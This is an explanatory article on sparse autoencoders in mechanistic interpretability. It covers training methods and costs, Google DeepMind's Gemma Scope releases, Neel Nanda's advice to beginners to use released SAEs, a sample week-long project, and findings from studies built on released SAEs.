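# Using released sparse autoencoders such as Gemma Scope instead of training your own

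## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it costs to train a full set

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with a single hidden layer, trained on the internal states of a language model. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and people can often name what a direction represents. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive. Google DeepMind has published two large sets for its open Gemma models, Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, advises newcomers to learn on released SAEs and not to worry about training their own.

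### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters and 42 layers, each activation has 3,584 entries.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their results to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) points out that earlier layers can affect later ones only through this stream. An error in the stream does much more harm to the model's predictions than an error in one MLP's output, which is usually small relative to the whole stream.

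Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron, meaning a single entry of an activation, would track one concept. In practice, neurons respond to many unrelated things, according to Google DeepMind's launch post, *Gemma Scope* (2024). The usual explanation is superposition. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes this as concepts sharing neurons, because a model often has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Sharing works because few concepts matter at any one moment. A passage about omelettes, for example, involves eggs but not relativity. SAEs use the same fact to separate the concepts again, by looking for a small number of directions that add up to the activation.

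### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write x for an activation with n entries. The encoder turns it into M strengths, with M much larger than n, and the decoder builds an approximation x̂ from those strengths:

f = JumpReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space. One direction together with its strength on each token makes up a latent, the set of all the directions is the dictionary, and M is the width. Training tries to make this loss small:

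loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term is λ times the number of latents with a strength above zero on this token. Averaged over many tokens, that number is the SAE's L0, the usual measure of sparsity. Without the second term, an SAE could use thousands of latents at once, too many for a person to interpret.

The JumpReLU function determines which latents are active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced it to SAEs, and both Gemma Scope sets use it. Each latent has a learned threshold, and JumpReLU sets the encoder's raw output for that latent (its pre-activation) to zero if it falls below the threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, if three latents have pre-activations of 0.3, 1.2 and 0.05 and each has a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU returns 0, 1.2 and 0, so one latent is active and the penalty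 is λ. The older ReLU function removes only negative numbers, so it would keep all three, at a penalty of 3λ. Subtracting 0.5 from every pre-activation before applying ReLU would also leave one active latent, but its strength would be 0.7 instead of 1.2, which would make the reconstruction worse.

Older SAEs also penalised the sum of the latents' strengths (L1) instead of the number of active latents. Shrinking a strength from 1.2 to 0.9 lowers that penalty even though the same latent is active, so the trained SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a concept is present. Penalising the count avoids this, but a small change to a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by averaging over many tokens, some of which have pre-activations very close to the threshold. Raising the threshold would switch those activations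 off, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. The training code estimates the net effect from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction gets worse if the window is too wide, and that the thresholds fail to train if it is too narrow.

SAE training doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent. Afterwards, a person or another language model labels a latent by reading the passages where it activates most strongly and looking for a common theme. One latent in Gemma Scope, for example, responds to idioms such as "hit the nail on the head".

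### The training pipeline

Training starts with running the language model over a large body of text and recording its activations. The choice of text can affect how well the SAEs work later. Of the types of text that Lieberum and colleagues tested, their SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and they suspect this is because the training data was mostly English. A few extremely large activations can also dominate the squared error. The Qwen Team (2026), which released SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models in *Qwen-Scope*, found these most often at the first token of a text and filtered them out. Ordinary activations also differ in size between layers by orders of magnitude. The Gemma Scope team rescaled them to a common average, because otherwise a λ that suits one layer would not suit another.

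The activations then have to be stored and shuffled. The team kept every number at 32-bit precision, which takes four bytes. For one site in Gemma 2 9B (one place in one layer), 8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes is about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 104 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues report about 100. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them one more time. The saving depends on fast disks, because a single training run on this model reads more than a gibibyte per second and slower disks leave the processors idle. The team wrote a server system so that several runs could share one stream of data. They also shuffled activations in buckets of about a million, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and would otherwise make each batch lopsided. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would add little,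 but did not check this systematically.

Whoever trains an SAE must also choose λ. The usual practice is to train several SAEs with different values, plot reconstruction error against L0, and treat any point on the curve as a reasonable choice. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this can be badly misleading. In its experiment, SAEs were trained on artificial activations generated from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With L0 at 18, some latents became mixtures of features. With L0 at 5, every latent did, each blending in features that tend to occur together. But the SAE with L0 at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features and held to the same L0 had 4.88. When L0 is too low, training therefore pushes towards the wrong dictionary, and the usual plot would rank it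 above the correct one.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the value at which the decoder's directions overlap least. On Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers that use only a few latents also performed best at that value. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low by this standard, which matters to people who download SAEs as well as those who train them.

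The training run itself is quick by the standards of language models. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations, for an SAE with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate 8 billion tokens take roughly a day. What comes out can still be poor:

- Some latents die, meaning that they stop activating on any text. The Qwen Team added an extra term to the loss and ended with a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs.
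- Some activate on more than a tenth of all tokens and tend to be hard to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these made up fewer than 0.06% of latents in an SAE of width 131,000.
- General latents can develop holes, a fault known as feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent that activates on every word starting with E except "Elephant", because a more specialised latent has taken that word over. The fault gets worse as dictionaries grow.

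Evaluation is the weakest step. The standard test replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the language model then predicts the next token. This measures how much information the SAE lost, but an SAE can score well with the wrong dictionary, as the artificial activations showed. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of tests, adds measures of how well latents separate concepts and how useful they are in practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of its evaluations and advises against using two of them at all. At one common setting, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. At another setting, rerunning one of the two on the same Gemma Scope SAE with five random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 23% of their mean. The most reliable evaluation uses 113 datasets, and even its scores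 did not easily distinguish close variants of the same design. Someone who trains their own SAE and adjusts a setting will often have no dependable way to tell whether the change helped.

### Gemma Scope

Training one SAE is manageable, and a small one requires far less than the figures above. Gemma Scope took a lot of resources because it covers so many layers and sites. It includes SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. With two widths at each site, that makes 408 SAEs. Gemma Scope also includes additional widths for a few layers, up to about a million latents, and SAEs for three layers of the 27B model.

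The main release holds over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. The team released over 2,000 SAEs, counting the versions at different sparsity levels. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, using the most for the widest. If each run takes a day, training an SAE of width 131,000 at each of the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B, with a single value of λ, would occupy the same eight chips for about four months.

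Training Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind also puts it at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. The stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes), and few university groups could manage that much computation or storage.

### Gemma Scope 2

The successor covers Gemma 3, a newer family with five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025), gives totals of approximately 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. In pebibytes, the unit used for the first release, the storage is about 98, nearly five times that of the first release.

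| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Partial coverage | 27B, three layers | none |
| Chat versions | 9B, three layers | all five sizes |
| Transcoders | one suite, for 2B | every layer of every model |
| Dictionaries spanning several layers | none | yes |
| Stored data | about 20 pebibytes | about 110 petabytes |
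| Trained parameters | hundreds of billions | over 1 trillion |

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the MLP and trace how latents in one layer produce latents in later layers.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also changed how the SAEs were trained. It used Matryoshka training, which fits several nested dictionaries of increasing size at once and requires the small ones to reconstruct the activation without help from the large ones. General concepts therefore have to stay intact in the small dictionaries, which reduces absorption. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs separated concepts far better than other designs, but reconstructed activations slightly less well. *Gemma Scope 2* also penalised latents that activate too often,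 and reports that this removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, the team trained the finished base SAEs further on replies that the Gemma models had written to real users' prompts.

The release also includes dictionaries that span several layers, for concepts represented across more than one. Crosscoders cover four layers of the residual stream. Cross-layer transcoders cover all the MLPs in a model, and the team trained these only for the two smallest model sizes. The compute they need rises steeply with the number of layers, because each latent can write to every later layer and the number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute by starting from the finished single-layer SAEs and skipping latents that duplicated one already chosen from an earlier layer.

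### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Decode Research's *SAELens* is a free, open-source Python library for loading, running and training SAEs. You can load one with a single command that names the release, layer and width. The model card for one of the chat models, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a medium L0, between 30 and 60, for most purposes.

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up released latents, see the text that activates them and test them on new sentences, without owning a graphics processor. It also hosts SAEs that David Chanin released in June for Gemma 4, which neither Gemma Scope release covers (Neuronpedia, 2026).

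## The case for starting with released SAEs

Nanda gives his advice on SAEs in a guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher, which he last updated on 2 September 2025. He lists four techniques that beginners should be able to code themselves on a small model such as GPT-2 Small:

- activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output
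- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples
- finding the passages in a dataset that most strongly activate a given neuron or latent
- using SAEs.

Learners need to write code that uses an SAE, but not code that trains one. Nanda repeats this point when he recommends exercises from ARENA, an open coding course in AI safety. He wants learners to get a sense of what SAEs are, their strengths and weaknesses, and how to use an open-source one, but tells them, "Don't worry about training them."

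He also warns against first projects that need a lot of computation, such as training cross-layer transcoders. None of the starter projects he suggests involves training an SAE, but two give practice in using one: finding the secret word that a model was trained to hide, and studying models that became broadly malicious after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code.

In December 2025 Nanda added a link to newer posts about his team's research but kept the September date and the same advice on SAEs.

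### Which ARENA exercises to do

Nanda tells readers to skim or skip "section 1" of ARENA's SAE chapter (then numbered 1.3.2). The chapter numbers its sections from zero, so anyone who takes "section 1" literally may skip the wrong part.

In section 0, on toy models of superposition, learners train a tiny network to represent several features in fewer dimensions, then train SAEs to recover them. Section 1, by far the longest, introduces SAEs on real language models. Learners load released SAEs with SAELens, look up latents on Neuronpedia, and rebuild the parts of a latent's page. Nanda probably meant the toy models, since section 1 teaches what he wants people to learn. Callum McDougall, who wrote the exercises, also says learners can skip the toy models if they want to go straight to real ones. Section 3 covers training SAEs on real models.

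McDougall split the chapter in early 2026. The exercises on individual SAEs are now 1.3.3, and those on tracing circuits (the chains of latents that carry out a computation) are in 1.4.2. In line with Nanda's advice, an unofficial study plan, arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, treats section 1 of 1.3.3 as the core work and training an SAE as optional.

### The argument

Nanda's remarks on SAEs are brief, and the reasons for them come from the rest of his guide. Put together, the argument has four premises:

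1. People learn to do research mainly by running experiments and seeing the results, so beginners should run many quick ones.
2. Beginners should therefore spend at most a month on the basics and one to five days on each early project.
3. Training an SAE uses up much of that time before the learner has found out anything about the language model.
4. Good SAEs already exist for models that suit a beginner.

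If all four hold, a beginner should download an SAE.

The premise about quick experiments comes from Nanda, who sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether you did something well. Feedback on writing, running and debugging an experiment comes within minutes or hours. It takes days for exploring a problem without getting stuck, weeks for knowing when to abandon a direction, and months for coming up with good research ideas. He recommends learning the quick skills first and relying on other people for the slow ones, for instance by extending someone else's paper instead of inventing a project. When experiments are fast, he suggests making a new plot every few minutes. Before running any experiment longer than half an hour, he would look for a quicker way to get the same information.

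In Nanda's timetable, the learner spends up to a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects. After that, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping each project at the end of its sprint unless it is going very well. Nanda calls the guide "deliberately highly opinionated" and doesn't compare people who learned this way with people who didn't, but the timetable is easy to try.

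The delay from training depends on the SAE. At the scale of Gemma Scope, choosing a sparsity setting takes several runs of a day each, which could fill a five-day project. A small SAE on a tiny model takes far less time to train, so the third premise is weak for someone who only wants to see how training works.

Debugging is a bigger problem for beginners than running time. If the latents look meaningless when you train your own SAE, the cause could be the training code, the sparsity setting or the choice of text, or the language model may simply not represent the concept in question. A beginner will have trouble telling which. A released SAE leaves fewer possible causes, because its makers have evaluated it and other people have used it.

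Nanda gave similar advice in his older *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend hackathon. He told participants to copy his demonstration notebook, run it on a free graphics processor and "not get involved in tech setup!" He was talking about software in general, to people who had two days to work.

The fourth premise is stronger now than when Nanda updated his guide. In September 2025 he suggested Alibaba's Qwen3 as the default model family to study, and called Gemma 3 decent among models that don't reason at length before answering. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 three months later. The premise still fails for any model without released SAEs. Nanda has a stake here because his team made both Gemma Scope sets, but the argument applies equally to SAEs from anyone else.

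### Cost and shared latents

Nanda's team has made a separate argument about cost, which also applies to experienced researchers. When it published the first Gemma Scope, it wrote that the expense of training a full set of SAEs had limited research outside industry, and that it hoped to make more ambitious safety work easier. This argument is mainly about full sets, which researchers need when they follow a computation through a whole model. McDougall and colleagues still describe good full sets as expensive compared with linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour). Downloading SAEs removes most of that cost difference, but it doesn't make them better than the cheaper methods at a given task.

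People who use the same SAE can also check each other's work. Neuronpedia has searchable pages for more than 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2, across ten models. Each latent has a fixed address made up of the model, the SAE and an index number. If a researcher reports that latent 2017 at layer 22 responds to some topic, a reader can open its page, look at the evidence and test other sentences on it. For a privately trained SAE, the researcher would first have to publish the weights and build the pages.

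A page is only a starting point, though. Neuronpedia has no explanation for that latent, although visitors can ask a language model to write one. The latent is active on 0.692% of tokens, and the output tokens it promotes most are mainly word fragments in several scripts, with no obvious theme. Someone still has to work out what it represents, if it represents anything a person would recognise.

### The 2024 grant

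As a donor, Nanda had previously weighed the value of training new SAEs. In 2024 Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind interpretability researcher, applied for $10,000 on the funding site Manifund for a project called *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*. He planned to compare designs and settings, publish what worked, and train SAEs for GPT-2 Small, then for models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters if he had enough money. Joseph Bloom, who ran SAELens, was to work with him.

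Nanda gave $4,000 of the $4,025 that McGrath raised. He thought finding the best way to train SAEs was highly valuable, because new methods were appearing with widely varying rigour and few people were replicating or combining them. But he said his main reason for not funding the full amount was the risk of duplicated work, since his own team was looking into similar questions and hoped to release SAEs at some point. He also said he didn't know much about McGrath's engineering skills, and would consider giving more if comparing the methods needed more computing power. He disclosed that Bloom was taking part in his mentoring programme, and that he expected his students to benefit from good open SAEs.

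This decision was about funding an experienced team, and Nanda didn't address what newcomers should learn. Like his later advice, it shows a reluctance to pay for SAEs that someone else is about to provide. It also shows that he saw value in research on training methods when the field hadn't settled them.

### Choosing a released SAE

Gemma Scope 2 offers many SAEs for each model, so a beginner needs a way to choose. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains which to use for which purpose.

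The team recommends residual-stream SAEs with a width of 262k and a medium L0 for finding latents connected with a behaviour or for steering a model. This matches the model card's advice, since 256k and 262k both refer to a width of 262,144 latents. Wider SAEs tend to split concepts more finely, which gives more detail but also more latents to search. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs and higher L0s improved reconstruction without much effect on how interpretable the latents were.

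For tracing circuits, Google DeepMind recommends the transcoders with an affine skip connection, an added linear path from input to output that lets the latents model the rest of the MLP's computation. Tracing takes a lot of compute in large models, so a width of 16k may be better there.

The team trained SAEs for every layer, but the full range of widths and L0s is available only at four depths, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The medium setting also exists only at those depths. In the 4B model they are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, counting from zero. McDougall and colleagues' loading example on the model card uses layer 12, which isn't one of them, so anyone who copies it will need to change the layer number.

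On Neuronpedia, McDougall and colleagues suggest that people new to interpretability start with the demo for the original Gemma Scope, which is easier. Neuronpedia also has a tutorial notebook for loading the newer SAEs.

### A week-long project on fiction and fact

Suppose you want to know whether the chat version of Gemma 3 4B internally distinguishes fictional from factual text. This would be a reasonable five-day project and needs no SAE training.

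Nanda points out that talking to a model is often the right first step. Here, you can give it some passages and ask which are fictional. This takes minutes and gives you something to compare the later results with.

The rest of the first day is for preparing the data, which should be pairs of short passages, one fictional and one factual, that are otherwise as alike as possible. One pair might be a plain report of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and an equally plain report of an earthquake in an invented city. If the fictional passages have more dialogue or a different tense, you may find latents for dialogue or tense instead. A language model can draft the pairs, but you should read them. A hundred pairs for the search and another fifty, on different topics, for the final test would be plenty.

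On the second day, you load the SAE. The release is listed on the model card as `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, and the SAE at layer 17 with the recommended settings is `layer_17_width_262k_l0_medium`. If you run out of memory, you can switch to the 16k version. Each passage should be in the model's chat format, because the wrong format can make results slightly worse without causing an error. You then record the activations after layer 17, run them through the SAE's encoder, and average each latent's strength over the passage's tokens, excluding the formatting tokens.

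For latent j, write f_j(p) for its average strength on passage p. With N pairs, the mean difference is:

d_j = (1/N) Σ [f_j(fiction_i) − f_j(fact_i)]

Latents with a large positive d_j are candidates for fiction, and those with a large negative d_j are candidates for fact. A few extreme passages can produce a large average, so it also helps to count, for each latent, how many pairs have a difference with the same sign as d_j.

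With this many latents, some will seem to track fiction by chance. With only ten pairs, a latent that is active in every passage but has nothing to do with fiction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being stronger on the fictional passage every time. If all 262,144 latents were like that, about 256 would pass. The real number would be much lower, because most latents are inactive on most passages, but ten pairs are still too few.

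You can spend the third day reading the top twenty candidates' Neuronpedia pages and writing down what you think each one responds to before testing it on new sentences. Neuronpedia draws its examples for this model from about 238,000 chat prompts, so a latent that seems to represent fiction may instead respond to requests for stories. Passages that separate fiction from style are especially useful tests, such as a true event told like a novel or an encyclopaedia entry about an imaginary country. A latent for fiction should respond to the encyclopaedia entry but not to the true story.

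On the fourth day, you pick one to three latents, fix a threshold for each, and run them on the fifty pairs you set aside, changing nothing after you see the scores. Then you train a linear probe on the original hundred pairs, using the average activation x from the same layer and tokens. The probe learns a vector w and a constant b, and labels a passage fictional when w·x + b is above zero. Because x has thousands of entries and there are only 200 training passages, the probe can fit its training data perfectly, so only its score on the new pairs shows how well it generalizes.

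The comparison could come out in several ways:

- If a latent and the probe both do well, the model's activations separate the two sets, and the latent gives you something that you can look up and try to name.
- If only the probe does well, the information is there but the SAE has no single latent for it. The SAE may have missed it or spread it over many latents.
- If a latent did well in the search and fails on the new pairs, it was probably tracking a topic or got through by luck.
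- If both do well on the new pairs but fail on the encyclopaedia entry and the true story, they have probably learned a difference in style.
- If both fail, try layer 22 before concluding anything about the model.

The probe has an advantage in this project because you already know what you are looking for. Nanda particularly recommends SAEs for cases where you don't. Here, they are more likely to help you find a latent you hadn't thought to test for, such as one for hoaxes or alternative history.

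Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model uses the distinction when it writes. To test that, you could add the latent's direction to the residual stream while the model answers factual questions and see whether it starts making things up. This test could fill the fifth day or become the first sprint of a longer project. Nanda also advises spending at least an hour at the end of each small project reviewing what worked and what you would do differently.

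## What research on released SAEs has found

Researchers have published a good deal of work using only SAEs that other people trained, with mixed results. Released SAEs have helped people find directions in a model that they could then test and manipulate. But when labelled examples are available, a linear probe usually classifies text at least as well. Nanda co-authored well-known studies with both kinds of result, and by 2025 he had decided that SAEs were getting too much of the field's attention.

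### Does the model recognise a name?

When asked about a person or film they have no information about, language models sometimes give made-up facts and sometimes decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that might explain the difference. They used Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, another released set of SAEs.

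They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded everything in between. For each latent j, they then looked at the last token of each name and calculated:

s_j = (share of unknown names that activate j) − (share of known names that activate j)

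The team ranked the latents by their lowest score across the four types and picked the top one, because a latent that responds only to obscure basketball players could score well on players and badly on everything else. The latent picked in Gemma 2 2B is active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men". Its counterpart for known names is active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

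The team then added the unknown-name direction to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Part of the mechanism is that turning up the unknown-name direction makes the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to it, even when the name is famous.

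This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, especially because the SAEs were trained on the base model and the effect appeared in the chat model. But the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models. The steering experiment used random latents as its control, so it doesn't show whether a direction from a linear probe would have worked as well.

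For a separate test, the team used an SAE that Joseph Bloom had released for an older chat model, Gemma 2B. They found a latent whose strength just before the answer helped predict whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Probing on 113 datasets

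An SAE calculates its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. An SAE can help a classifier only by making the right concept easier to pick out, which should matter most when the training data is scarce or poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, whose tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama Scope.

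Each SAE probe was a linear classifier trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe.

With so many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baselines on the test data by luck. To guard against this, the team chose methods as a practitioner would have to, before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded only that method's test score. They did this once with the SAE probes among the options and once without.

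With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The choices on the other 99 datasets did not change, so the SAE probes must have scored worse on average than the methods they replaced.

SAE probes also showed no overall advantage in the harder conditions where the team expected them to have an edge. Cutting the training data to as few as two examples, or making one class up to 19 times as common as the other, gave SAE probes no meaningful average advantage. With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, an SAE probe did no better than the ordinary linear probe. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language, the ordinary probe usually generalised better.

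SAE probes do have the advantage that you can read what they rely on. One probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one labelled as being about materials for scientific experiments. The team asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the eight by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the altered test set by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a dataset about logical entailment. But simpler methods gave similar results to SAEs when the team looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data in the datasets themselves.

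### Answerable questions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) focused on whether a question can be answered from the information given, a single, more abstract concept. The study used the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2, at layers 20 and 31, with a width of 131,000.

One study searched for good latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, then tried the best ones on four other datasets. One of these consisted of small equations, some of which could be solved from the given values, such as n / v given n and v, and some of which couldn't, such as n × t given only n and u.

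On SQuAD, the best single latents at layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8, against 0.9 for linear probes. This gap is unsurprising because the probes had far more parameters to fit. Both methods were inconsistent on the other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD, and some did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

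At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues also found good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they were different from the ones that the search on SQuAD had picked. So in this case the SAE had learned useful latents that the usual search failed to find. The same could happen to anyone who picks a latent from one dataset, as in the fiction project, which is a reason to test on topics and formats that the search didn't include.

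### Two studies with Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 has pages on Neuronpedia, so researchers can study its latents' labels as well as the SAEs. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether a latent labelled with a topic still responds when the same content appears in another language. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word.

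Karne first measured the overlap between the latents active on two texts by dividing the number active on both by the number active on either. The overlap averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many latents therefore respond to meaning across languages.

Karne then took latents that had a label describing the content and were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a latent failed to activate on another version of the sentence.

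| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, reworded | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

One latent labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, responds to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the versions but not in Serbian Cyrillic, a gap the label does not indicate.

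The gap between English and Serbian is probably too large in this table, because Karne chose latents that already worked in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, and at layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. In some of the missed cases, a more general latent may have activated instead. Karne also used 16k SAEs with an L0 of 10 to 20, which are narrower and sparser than Google DeepMind recommends for this kind of search.

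Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used Gemma Scope 2 to study what happens inside a model during fine-tuning on a narrow task. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, harmful requests and the use of software tools, and ran the same test texts through the model before and after fine-tuning.

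Chopra compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The activations barely changed, with a similarity of at least 0.96 throughout, but the latents changed far more. For the model trained on logical inference, the similarity of the latents at layer 22 fell to 0.557 according to the results table, or 0.509 according to the introduction. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning makes substantial changes that are not visible in the raw activations.

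That may be right, but the thresholds in an SAE could produce some of the same effect. If a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and its pre-activation moves from 0.51 to 0.49, its strength drops from 0.51 to zero. Any small change to the activation will switch some latents on or off. Chopra didn't try a random change of the same size, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from what the model learned.

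Chopra has weaker evidence for a second finding, that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers. The paper bases this on safety training affecting 30 latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method lists the ten most affected latents for each unusually disruptive direction of change it finds. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts reflect only a difference between three directions and one, in a single training run. Chopra also finds it striking that latents for computer code were the largest affected group at layer 22 in two tasks without any programming, making up five of 20 latents in one task and four of 10 in the other.

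### What the released sets made possible

None of these five studies would have been practical for the researchers if they had needed to train the SAEs first. *HalluSAE* (2026), a study on detecting made-up answers, used a Gemma Scope SAE for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and ran on eight consumer graphics cards. At a day per SAE, training those 42 would have taken six weeks on eight of Google's chips, without retraining any to adjust the sparsity setting. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of how stable sets of latents are, covers SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3, at several sparsity levels, and for three other model families.

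The supply of released SAEs also limited what people could study. Heindrich and colleagues worked on Gemma 2 because few good SAEs existed for chat models, and they found no latents for answerability in the Llama 3 SAEs they tried. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, used Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. No Gemma Scope existed for Gemma 4, so the project had to train its own SAE for that model.

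Released SAEs let people outside the big companies find out where the method fails. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT and Heindrich was visiting Oxford, although Nanda and another member of his team co-wrote the probing study. Released SAEs also make it easy to pick a concept and a dataset and report that some latent separates the classes, without any particular reason to expect an SAE to help.

The negative results are weak evidence against downloading SAEs instead of training them. Neither the probing study nor the answerability study compared released SAEs with ones trained for the task, and a beginner's own SAE would probably do no better as a classifier. If anything, the results make weeks of training seem less worthwhile. They are, however, a good reason for a beginner to run a linear probe alongside any SAE experiment that has labelled data. Both studies predate Gemma Scope 2, whose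 changes to training could improve results on the same tests.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025 Nanda's team announced that it was deprioritising SAE research. On the 80,000 Hours podcast later that year, Nanda said he had once thought SAEs might be a game changer and now considered them "a fairly useful tool" that is sometimes the right one. He admitted he had written the announcement a little provocatively, to help move the field on, and said people had often misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work.

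He gave several reasons. Training rewards sparsity, which is only a proxy for interpretability, and an SAE can become sparser while its latents become less interpretable, as happens in feature absorption. SAEs aren't trained to find any particular concept, so their directions tend to be less exact than those found by searching for one deliberately. Many concepts are missing altogether, and even SAEs with over ten million latents have problems. SAEs are also expensive to train.

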